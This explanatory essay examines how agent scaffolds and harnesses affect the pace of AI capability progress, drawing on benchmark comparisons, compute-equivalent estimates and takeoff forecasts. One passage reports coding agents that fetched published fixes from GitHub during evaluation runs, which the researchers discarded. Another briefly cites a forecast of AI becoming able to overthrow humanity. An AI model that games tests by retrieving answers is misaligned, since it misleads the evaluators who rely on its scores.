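# Whether tooling and scaffolding make AI capability progress smoother or slower

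## What scaffolding is, and what smoother or slower progress would mean

Scaffolding is the software that developers put around a trained AI model so that the model can carry out a task rather than answer a single prompt. It gives the model instructions, runs programs for it, stores the results and calls the model again until the task ends. Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code combine a language model with a scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness".

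People who forecast AI disagree about how tooling and scaffolding affect the pace of progress. Better scaffolding may speed progress up because it can improve a model's performance without retraining, but it may also slow progress down because it takes time to build and fit into existing work. Some forecasters expect it to make progress steadier, while others expect gains to accumulate unused and then arrive together. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since "progress" can mean a test score, a working product or a rise in economic output, and "slow" can mean either a low average rate or an absence of jumps.

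### From a bare model to an agent

Suppose a programmer wants to fix a bug that lets people log in to a website with an empty password field. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a similar bug as an example task. The programmer starts with a bare model, which is just the trained neural network with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed. Software converts the request into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model generates more tokens one at a time, and the software converts them back into words. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It also has no access to the website's code, so the programmer gets only general advice about password checks.

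Prompt engineering means wording the input so that a fixed model gives a better answer. The programmer pastes in the faulty function so that the answer is about the right code, adds an example of a good fix and tells the model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). But *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, notes that wording cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, keep track of a changing situation or recover from a failed step. The programmer is still in effect the scaffold, copying the fix into the file, running the tests and carrying the error messages back to the model.

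A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine, a terminal or a test runner. The model cannot run anything itself, so it outputs structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, and the scaffold runs the tool. For example, the model might name the terminal and give a command that prints a file.

The agent loop is the part of the scaffold that ties these calls together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex. Codex first assembles a prompt from model-specific instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the model may change and when it must ask permission, the current directory, and the programmer's request. If the model responds with a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model responds with a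 message and no tool call, and control returns to the user. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* follows a request much like the login one through this loop. The agent might read several files, run the tests to see what fails, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a style error and run the tests one last time.

The prompt grows with every cycle, and one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. But each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per model call. So Codex also has to replace the accumulated history with a shorter version once it passes a set length, which Bolin calls compaction.

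An agent, then, is a model and a scaffold that together take a series of actions towards a goal. Guo and colleagues write it as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, for model and harness, and they divide H into six parts:

- an observation interface, which turns terminal output, screenshots and the like into something the model can read
- a context manager, which selects what enters the prompt
- the control loop
- an action interface, which turns the model's output into commands
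- a store for files and history
- a layer of checks, such as tests, permissions and rollback

An agent's test score reflects the model and its scaffold, or harness, working together, as Anthropic notes in its definitions. If an agent repairs more bugs this year than last, the score alone does not show whether the model, the scaffold or both improved. Evaluators try to get the best performance a given model can produce, which they call elicitation, but their results still depend on how good a scaffold they build.

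### Where the model ends and the scaffold begins

The terms "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled definitions. Hugging Face wrote its glossary after one of its staff heard many differing explanations of them at a 2026 machine-learning conference. Some engineers use "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output formats that the model works from, and "harness" for the execution loop. In wider usage, both words cover everything except the model, which is the sense that matters for questions about the pace of progress.

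Even in the wider usage, the same piece of software can be either a tool or scaffolding. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, defines a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. A tool is something the model calls. Suppose the login agent hands the job of writing new tests to a sub-agent, which has its own model and its own loop. The main model sends the sub-agent a request and gets back an answer, as with any other tool, but the sub-agent's loop is scaffolding for the model inside it. Memory is ambiguous in another way, because a model can use a tool to write notes to a file, and the scaffold can then build the next prompt from those notes.

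The AISafety.info definition of scaffolding normally excludes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of data, because fine-tuning changes the model's internals. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, uses a broader term, "schlep", in *Scale, schlep, and systems*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Schlep is the unglamorous work of turning a model into a usable system, and it includes prompting, fact-checking steps, fine-tuning, tools and ordinary product engineering. Because schlep covers more than scaffolding, evidence for a claim about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

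The line between model and scaffold also moves over time. In absorption, developers train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the weights, as Guo and colleagues describe, so that a later model does unaided what earlier models needed a scaffold for. Compaction in Codex is a stranger case. In an early version, the user typed a command, Codex prompted the model for a summary, and the summary replaced the history. OpenAI has since moved the job to its own servers, which return an encrypted item that only they can read. A developer who pays for access to "the model" now also gets this function, which began as part of the scaffold.

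In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Alex Zhang (2026) predicts that the "language models" people use in the near future will be what engineers now call scaffolds. He points out that before 2017, a language model was simply a probabilistic function from text to text, which need not be a single neural network. His own "recursive language models" fit that definition because they accept and return text, with a scaffold that lets a neural model call itself inside a programming session. He also bets that developers badly underuse existing neural models, so clever scaffolds can add more now than they could earlier in the decade, though he offers this as intuition, without measurements.

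He is right that a user who sends and receives text cannot see where the network stops. An engineer can, because the network is harder to change than the scaffolding around it. According to Hugging Face's glossary, correcting a mistake in a prompt requires retraining if the model saw the prompt during training, but in a deployed system it means editing some text and releasing it again. For the pace of progress, the useful distinction is between what takes a training run to change and what people can edit afterwards.

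### Capability, usefulness and economic effect

For the login agent, progress could mean greater capability under test, such as fixing a larger share of the bugs in a standard test. It could mean greater usefulness in deployment, where a real team clears more bugs with the agent's help, after counting the time spent checking its results. It could also mean a greater economic effect, where software becomes cheaper or more plentiful across the economy.

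The same split appears in older technologies. In its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, lists things one could measure about the cotton gin, including how much cotton a gin can process per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, how much users actually process per day, and the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton. A new gin might greatly increase the first figure but barely change the third.

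Reliability is one of several things that separate a test result from a useful product. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts looks strong in a test, but Anthropic calculates that its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42% (0.75³), and a customer-facing service needs it to succeed every time. Test designers sometimes get closer to real work by using a time horizon, though this still measures capability under test. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

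Usefulness can also increase sharply while capability barely changes. Cotra's example is ChatGPT, which used the same basic technology as InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. InstructGPT's users were mostly researchers, who worked through an interface full of technical settings, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Cotra attributes the difference to presentation, user experience and marketing.

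Forecasters of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, make a similar distinction. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, which he considers much more sensitive to deployment decisions and bottlenecks. His report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures the time from AI that *could* readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. What AI could automate depends on more than its intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of plumbing, which a very intelligent AI still cannot do until someone connects it to a robot. Economists use the term complement for anything that must be in place before a technology yields its benefits, whether equipment, data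 access, skills or a new way of organising the work.

### Speed and shape

Speed is the average rate at which one of these quantities rises over a period. Shape concerns the size of the largest single step compared with the earlier trend. AI Impacts measures a step in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the invention is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years or more as a substantial discontinuity and one of a hundred years or more as a large one.

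AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports ten events in which progress clearly jumped more than a century ahead of its previous trend, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The researchers searched for jumps, so the count proves that large ones happen but is weak evidence of how often they do.

The invented figures below apply the method to four metrics over ten years.

| Path | Earlier trend, units a year | The next ten years | Average rate | Largest jump |
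|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and smooth | 20 | 20 every year | 20 | none |
| Fast and abrupt | 10 | 10 in nine years, 210 in the other | 30 | 20 years |
| Slow and smooth | 2 | 2 every year | 2 | none |
| Slow and abrupt | 1 | 1 in nine years, 31 in the other | 4 | 30 years |

The slow and abrupt path gains more in its best year than the fast and smooth path does, 31 units against 20, but only a fifth as much over the decade. Progress can be smooth even when its steps grow. If a metric has been doubling every year and continues to, each step is larger than the last but still on trend.

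Much confusion about takeoff comes from treating "gradual" as a synonym for "slow". In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, Davidson expected AI to take less than a year to go from expert-human level at AI research to being able to easily overthrow humanity. Progress would remain continuous but become much faster because AI would be doing the research. Astral Codex Ten notes that, in the older vocabulary, the "slow" takeoff lies above the "fast" one on a graph, because its early gains begin to compound before the "fast" takeoff's jump.

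If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once, the AI Impacts method records no discontinuity, because the metric has only returned to its trend. The same would be true if clumsy tools kept the usefulness of coding agents flat for three years and one good product then restored the old trend within a month. A company that had to reorganise its work in that month would consider the change abrupt, and judged by the size of the step alone, it would be right. A description of the shape of progress therefore needs to include both the size of the step and whether it carried the metric above its earlier trend.

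### Four claims about tooling

The literature contains four claims about how tooling affects progress. They conflict less than they seem to, since tooling could raise test scores quickly and still delay the economic effect.

- Tooling adds speed: Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence that schlep improves AI systems on top of the gains from larger models, and that the two can reinforce each other.
- Tooling causes delay: Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that building products around a capability and changing how people work takes far longer than reaching the capability.
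- Tooling smooths progress: Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, holds that early work on agents uses up overhang, the capability that existing models could deliver with better tooling but do not yet deliver, and so leaves less of it for a sudden release.
- Tooling stores up jumps: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects integration work to lag behind the models until much more capable agents need little of it, so that a large part of the economic gain arrives at once.

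## How scaffolding raises what a fixed model can do

A scaffold doesn't change a model's weights, so it can raise a score only by changing the text it gives the model or what it does with the model's output. Researchers worked out most of the basic techniques between 2020 and 2023, usually one at a time and on models far weaker than today's, and coding agents now combine them.

### The working parts

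Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, takes the least effort to add. Each written step becomes input for the next, which breaks a long calculation into several short ones. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on two sets of arithmetic word problems, this helped the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than an increase to 540 billion parameters did. However, the model had to generate up to ten times as much text. Its answer also may not depend on the steps it writes. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents working on scientific problems gathered evidence and then went on without using it in 68% of runs.

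Tool calls give the model facts that it would otherwise have to guess. The login agent, for instance, gets the real error message from the test runner. Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a translator after a little fine-tuning. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Access to the translator did not significantly improve its translation.

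Some models fail to use their tools at all. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested small models that run on a laptop, and with one scaffold the model never called a tool in 21 of 72 runs. A tool can also raise a model's score without making it more capable. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) gave coding agents web access in some early runs, and in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

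Memory and context selection reduce everything so far (files, commands, results and notes from earlier sessions) to a selection that fits the context window. Without selection, a long task overflows the window. Liu and Han report that overflow ended 11 of 45 attempts at difficult tasks by mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that keeps its whole history, when it used the model Qwen3.8-27B. Two agents that compact the history lost at most one attempt per run to overflow. However, most of the overflows came on tasks that the other agents also failed, so a better memory would have saved few of those attempts. Selection can also drop something the model needs. If a summary of the login agent's work leaves out the one test that failed on an empty password, the model may repair something else.

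Scaffolding can split a large task into smaller ones, prompt a model separately for each, and combine the answers. In Parsel, a 2023 system that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model breaks a programming problem into functions and describes each in ordinary language, with tests attached. A second model writes several versions of each function, and a program searches for a combination that passes the tests. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems in a coding benchmark on which two earlier systems had solved at most 14.5%. Splitting works less well when the parts depend on each other or nothing tests them. AutoGPT, a popular 2023 agent, had GPT-4 write its own list of sub-tasks and work through them. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found that AutoGPT did noticeably worse than a very simple loop around the same model.

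A scaffold can check a finished attempt and, if the attempt fails, send the model back to work, preferably with an error message. Running the check matters more than telling the model to check. Wang and Huang's harness runs tests on the agent's working folder and rejects a claim of completion if they fail. When they switched off five of its six completion checks, the average score on 18 new tasks fell by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same demand in the task text, without the checks, did not close the gap. Wang and Huang note that in earlier research, models often failed to correct themselves without outside feedback.

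### Three attempts at a 40% task

Suppose the login agent repairs a bug on 40% of attempts and has a test that always shows whether a repair works. It starts afresh after each failure and stops once a repair works or it has made three attempts. If failures are independent, all three attempts fail with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so testing and retrying raise the agent's success rate from 40% to 1 − 0.216 = 78.4% without any change to the model.

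Failures are rarely independent, though, because some bugs are harder than others. Suppose half the bugs are easy and the agent repairs them on 70% of attempts, while the other half are hard and it repairs them on 10%, so the average is still 40%. Three attempts then repair 97.3% of the easy bugs (1 − 0.3³) but only 27.1% of the hard ones (1 − 0.9³), or 62.2% overall. In the extreme case, retrying adds nothing because the agent always repairs the same 40% of bugs and never the others.

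A weak check is similarly harmful. Suppose the agent's tests accept every correct repair but also 30% of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 40% chance of ending the job correctly, an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) of ending it wrongly and a 42% chance of leading to another attempt. With up to three attempts, the agent succeeds 0.4 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42²) = 63.9% of the time and presents a wrong repair as finished 28.7% of the time.

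| Success within three attempts | Check catches every wrong repair | Check accepts 30% of wrong repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every bug has a 40% chance | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Half have a 70% chance, half 10% | 62.2% | 54.0% |

Real agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks each time they try. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in its developer's own harness, attempted each of 45 software bugs four times and succeeded on 70.6% of attempts. If every attempt had been an independent draw at that rate, it would have succeeded at least once on 99.2% of the bugs, but it did so on only 88.9%. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, one model in the Codex harness attempted each task three times and passed 63.7% of attempts. If those attempts had been independent, it would have passed all three on 25.8% of tasks (0.637³), but it did so on 51.0%.

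Best-of-four scores also overstate how useful a scaffold is in practice, because the benchmark uses hidden tests to identify the successful run. A programmer without those tests has to choose among the attempts using whatever checks are available.

### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

A gain of ten points on a maths test and a gain of ten points on a coding test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have to multiply a model's training compute (the total amount of calculation in training) to get the same improvement without the technique. The estimate has four steps:

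1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a plain model would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM with worked reasoning did better than the 540-billion-parameter version without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the larger version used about 9 times as much. Worked reasoning therefore improved performance by at least as much as that increase in compute.

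Davidson and colleagues calculated such figures for five types of technique. Most were above 5 and many were above 20. The table gives the range of headline figures for each type. The gain from a single technique can vary widely between benchmarks. Reasoning steps gave a gain above 67 on a letter-joining task, and retrieval of stored text added almost nothing on two of the four datasets its developers tried.

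| Type | Examples | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, as a multiple of the plain model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a web browser, retrieval of stored text | over 13 to over 43 | about 1 |
| Prompting | solved examples, reasoning steps | over 9 to over 26 | 5 to 50 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 | about 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | a second model that rates the attempts | about 6 to over 26 | 1 to 200 |
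| Data for fine-tuning | cleaned data, human feedback | about 5 to over 3,900 | usually 1 |

The largest gain in the table, above 3,900, is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. That figure is for following instructions, and InstructGPT had no gain on many other language benchmarks. A plain model of that period tended to continue a text rather than follow the instructions in it, so the ratio is large mostly because the plain model was badly suited to the test.

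The method has other limits. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took results from the papers that introduced each technique, and researchers tend to introduce a technique on a task that suits it. The agent figure rests on one coding benchmark, where GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat plain GPT-4, which they estimate took ten times as much compute to train. For many scaffolds they could give no figure, because a bare model could not do the task however much compute was used to train it. They also did not determine how much the gains add up when several techniques are combined, and when they repeated the reasoning-step estimate with newer models, the gain was smaller. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out that agent scaffolds have since become much more complex.

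In 2024, METR tested successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers, answering research questions and making rough numerical estimates. With the simplest scaffold, which offered only a terminal and Python, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release succeeded on 30%. OpenAI's fine-tuning had therefore added about 26 percentage points (calculated before rounding), roughly as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

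METR then kept that release fixed and added tools to the scaffold for browsing, file editing, vision and structured reasoning. Finally, it added a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Both numbers could be off. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 26 points may overstate what fine-tuning added. It also left obvious techniques untried and lacked full access to the model, so better engineers might have found more than 8 points, and METR expected that substantial gains were still possible. Even so, the result seems at odds with a tenfold compute-equivalent gain for agents. Part of the explanation is that METR's tasks allowed only one submission, whereas METR noted that papers on agents such as LATS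 assume the agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each.

### The same model in different harnesses

By 2026 researchers were comparing whole harnesses, most often on SWE-bench and similar benchmarks. These collect real bug reports from public software projects, and an agent solves one if its code changes pass the project's tests.

In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), the model GLM 5.1, running in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, solved 19.3% of 350 software bugs with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 71.2% with a full one. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%, which other writers still quote.) With the minimal connection, the model had to write its patch as text, in a format where a wrong line number or a missing final line break makes the whole patch unusable. The evaluation software could not apply 69.1% of these patches.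 With the full connection, the model edited the files directly and software generated the patch from those edits, which reduced the share of patches that could not be applied to below 1.5%.

So most of this gain comes from fixing patches that the software couldn't apply. It could apply 30.9% of the minimal version's patches, and 19.3% of all tasks ended in success, so about 62% of the usable patches were correct. If the unusable ones had been equally good, the minimal version would have scored about 62%, and everything else in the full connection would account for about 9 of the 52 points. This rough estimate probably overstates the effect of fixing the patches a little, because short, simple patches are both easier to format and more likely to be right.

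Zheng and colleagues also ran seven properly connected harnesses with three models, three times each. The largest gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points, with Qwen 3.6-flash. GenericAgent, a harness designed to use few tokens, scored lowest with every model. Without GenericAgent and a variant derived from it, the gap falls to 10.3 points for Qwen and to about 4 and 6 points for the other two models. GenericAgent works properly and costs less to run. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it cost $12 for the full set of bugs, compared with $36 for the best harness.

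ClawBeat's *Fryday #8* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article by Aleksandr Korolev, reports another large spread in a comparison of ten coding harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Depending on the harness, GLM-5.2 scored from 23.2% to 52.4% and the smaller Gemma 4 from 15.2% to 36.0%. The correlation between the harness rankings for the two models was −0.05, so a harness's rank with one model did not predict its rank with the other. The summary does not explain why the worst harnesses did so badly. A connection fault like the one in the GLM 5.1 case is an obvious possibility, and the figures deserve little weight until someone rules it out.

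Liu and Han ran seven models in the harnesses Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then reran the same combinations with nothing changed, a control that most of these comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. On the remaining tasks, two harnesses running the same model scored within 5 points of each other in eight of the twelve comparisons.

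Two gaps were larger. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points on the larger set of tasks. The model's responses sometimes hit a length limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not ask the model to continue. This happened in 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase supports the explanation that the limit contributed to the gap, but it was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks.

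*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected edition of SWE-bench Pro, similarly compares three scaffolds. Two of its models score above 95% in all three, so their scores can barely differ between scaffolds. The benchmarks vary in difficulty, so only the spreads in the last column are comparable across them.

| Source | Model | Harnesses | Lowest and highest score | Spread, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
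| ClawBeat | GLM-5.2 | 10 | 23.2%, 52.4% | 29.2 |
| ClawBeat | Gemma 4 26B | 10 | 15.2%, 36.0% | 20.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen 3.6-flash | 7 | 38.5%, 62.8% | 24.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GLM 5.1 | 7 | 62.9%, 73.1% | 10.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 7 | 71.5%, 81.7% | 10.2 |
| Liu and Han | Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 70.1%, 79.3% | 9.2 |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 93.1%, 95.1% | 2.0 |
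| Liu and Han | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 81.8%, 83.6% | 1.8 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Inkling | 3 | 84.1%, 91.6% | 7.5 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Kimi K3 | 3 | 96.0%, 97.7% | 1.7 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores had a spread of 10.2 points in a comparison of seven harnesses and 1.8 points in a comparison of three. Most of the seven are general-purpose assistants that Zheng and colleagues adapted to software repair, while the three are mature coding agents. The measured harness effect therefore depends heavily on how weak the worst harness in the comparison is.

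The same caution applies to evidence that scaffolds hardly matter. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 1.5% of the explained variation in their 25,000 agent runs to the scaffold and 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability. But they compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops that call tools, while their models ranged from GPT-4o to the considerably stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scaffold's share would have been larger in a study with similar models and very different scaffolds.

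Harnesses differ much more in token use than in score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. A given model's success rate varied by 0 to 8 points across harnesses, and the tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. A harness that reaches the same score with a fraction of the tokens doesn't raise measured capability, but it may determine whether a company can afford to use the agent.

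### A low floor and a plateau

These results fit the hypothesis that scaffolding has diminishing returns. Without a working agent loop, a model scores close to zero on tasks that require action. The first few components greatly increase the share of tasks solved, and further engineering adds little.

The hypothesis draws on *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents and divides each into seven subsystems, such as the loop, the tools, memory and safety controls. The smallest agent, mini-SWE-agent, covers all seven in about 100 lines of code. It has a loop, a prompt template, a single tool (the terminal), a list of past messages, and limits on cost and steps, but no sub-agents. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are still in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues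 conclude that a scaffold needs very little to work. In their view, the larger systems differ more in safety, error recovery, cost control and room for extensions than in the tasks they complete.

They ran no tests themselves, and the scores they cite come from developers who used different models at different dates. Liu and Han's experiment is therefore the better evidence. Claude Code sends the model 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Averaged over four models, the two scaffolds' success rates on about 400 tasks differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Removing Claude Code's editing tools, removing its terminal or going back to a release from a year earlier each changed Claude Opus 5's result on the hard tasks by at most one task. Liu and Han also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues of 35 consecutive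 releases of one scaffold. With the model fixed, the score did not improve significantly over those releases, and token use nearly doubled. Similarly, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex beat METR's own simpler scaffolds with the two models it tested.

There is also good evidence for the steep part of the curve, where basic scaffolding brings large gains, but the size of the gain depends on the starting point. GLM 5.1 rose from 19.3% to 71.2% largely because the minimal connection did not let it edit a file. Wang and Huang found a similar gain with small models. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.821 out of 1 in their own harness and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three, the agent mostly stopped early rather than giving wrong answers. It stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although it had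 at least ninety, and 31 runs scored zero. Wang and Huang designed both their harness and the tasks, which is a reason to discount the size of the gap. But the other three harnesses assume large cloud models, and small models seem to need more support before the gains level off.

It is less clear whether the plateau reflects scaffolding itself or the choice of tests. Bug repair suits a minimal scaffold unusually well, because the agent can take every action it needs through the terminal and check its work with the project's own tests. Most of the tasks would take a skilled programmer less than four hours, so cross-session memory and teams of sub-agents have little chance to help. Liu and Han found the same plateau in spreadsheet editing and data analysis, though with only one model. Memory still matters a good deal when the context window is small. Liu and Han cite a study in which a context-management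 package nearly doubled a small model's score with a 20,000-token window.

Gains from scaffolding can level off in one kind of work while other kinds have barely begun to benefit. One of the agents that Davidson and colleagues reviewed connected GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and a liquid-handling robot. It could then plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals, which GPT-4 could not have done alone because it had no way to move liquids. Each such connection can produce a steep gain, but only once for each kind of work. If the hypothesis is right, scaffolding adds to a fixed model's capability mainly when people connect the model to new kinds of work, and much less when they refine a harness that already functions.

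## Whether better models need less scaffolding

A scaffold that helps today's model may help the next one more, less or not at all. Progress speeds up if stronger models gain more from scaffolding, because better tools then add to the gains from better training and each increases the other's effect. If stronger models gain less, scaffolding mostly brings forward results that the next model would have reached anyway, and has little effect on the long-run rate of progress.

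### Predictions from before the evidence

In October 2023, Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence that scaffolding would help more capable models more. She noted that chain-of-thought prompting worked only on sufficiently large models and helped the more powerful ones more. She expected the same of more elaborate aids, such as a text editor in which a model could backtrack and revise, or a separate channel in which it could write notes to itself for days. She compared this to how a scratchpad helps a genius mathematician more than a six-year-old.

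The opposite prediction follows from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that over decades of work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that used far more computation later overtook those programs. By analogy, a scaffold that makes a model find the bug, write a plan and then edit the file encodes somebody's understanding of programming, and a model with enough practice should eventually do better without it. However, Sutton named learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. A scaffold that runs many attempts and keeps the one that passes a test is a form of search, so his argument applies to scripted steps but not to all scaffolds.

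Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who both write about AI safety, debated the same question in 2023 under Christiano's post about language model agents. Christiano said he would bet on widening gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after a chain of thought and its answers with tools. He guessed that end-to-end training, in which developers reward a model for completing whole tasks, would make at most a marginal difference, while Habryka expected it to make a big one. Habryka thought a company like OpenAI would rely mainly on reinforcement learning and add a little scaffolding that wasn't very important. He also predicted that models would come to do internally the reasoning they then wrote out in a chain of thought. Another participant expected clumsy scaffolds to manage many tasks passably before trained agents did them well, because training is expensive.

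Developers have since done much of the training that Habryka expected. Guo and colleagues' examples include DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to reason in several steps, and WebRL and ComputerRL, whose developers trained agents on websites and computer desktops. Training models to reason made at least one piece of scaffolding nearly redundant. In 2025, the Prompting Science reports from the Wharton School found that telling such models to think step by step added little and made them slower.

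Christiano was more accurate about the reasoning itself. Models no longer need a prompt to make them reason, but they still write their reasoning out as text before they answer, and the user still pays for that text. The user can usually switch this mode off.

### Shrinking gains on bug repair

The best evidence that scaffolding helps less as models improve comes from software repair. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected scores from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard for Claude models listed with several scaffolds. The OpenHands scaffold scored 13.6 points higher than the minimal mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

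A scaffold's lead in percentage points can shrink simply because a model that already solves most tasks has little room to improve. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a success rate p, correct for this ceiling. An increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises a success rate of 50% to 62%, but a rate of 90% only to 94%. If the ceiling fully explained the shrinking lead, a scaffold's gain in log-odds would stay about the same across models. The table converts the leaderboard figures to log-odds.

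| Scaffold | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain, points | Gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 0.39 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 0.18 |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 0.57 |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| "Tools" entry | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| "Tools" entry | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
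| "Tools" entry | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 0.27 |

The gains also shrink when measured in log-odds, so the ceiling on scores explains only a small part of the decline. The ceiling matters more at higher scores. Liu and Han found a gap between harnesses of 9.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5. In log-odds, the two gaps are much closer, at 0.49 and 0.36, because Opus 5.5 was already near the ceiling. A 2-point gap is also hard to distinguish from chance.

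The leaderboard figures also give a rough idea of how scaffolds affect the pace of progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands solved 66.4% of the tasks, slightly more than Claude 4 Sonnet did in mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic released the two models about three months apart, so on this benchmark the better scaffold raised the score about as much as three months of model progress. The jump from 3.7 to 4 was also smaller in OpenHands, at 4.0 points compared with 12.1 in mini-SWE-agent. The comparison is uncontrolled, because separate teams submitted the entries and may have tuned their scaffolds to particular models.

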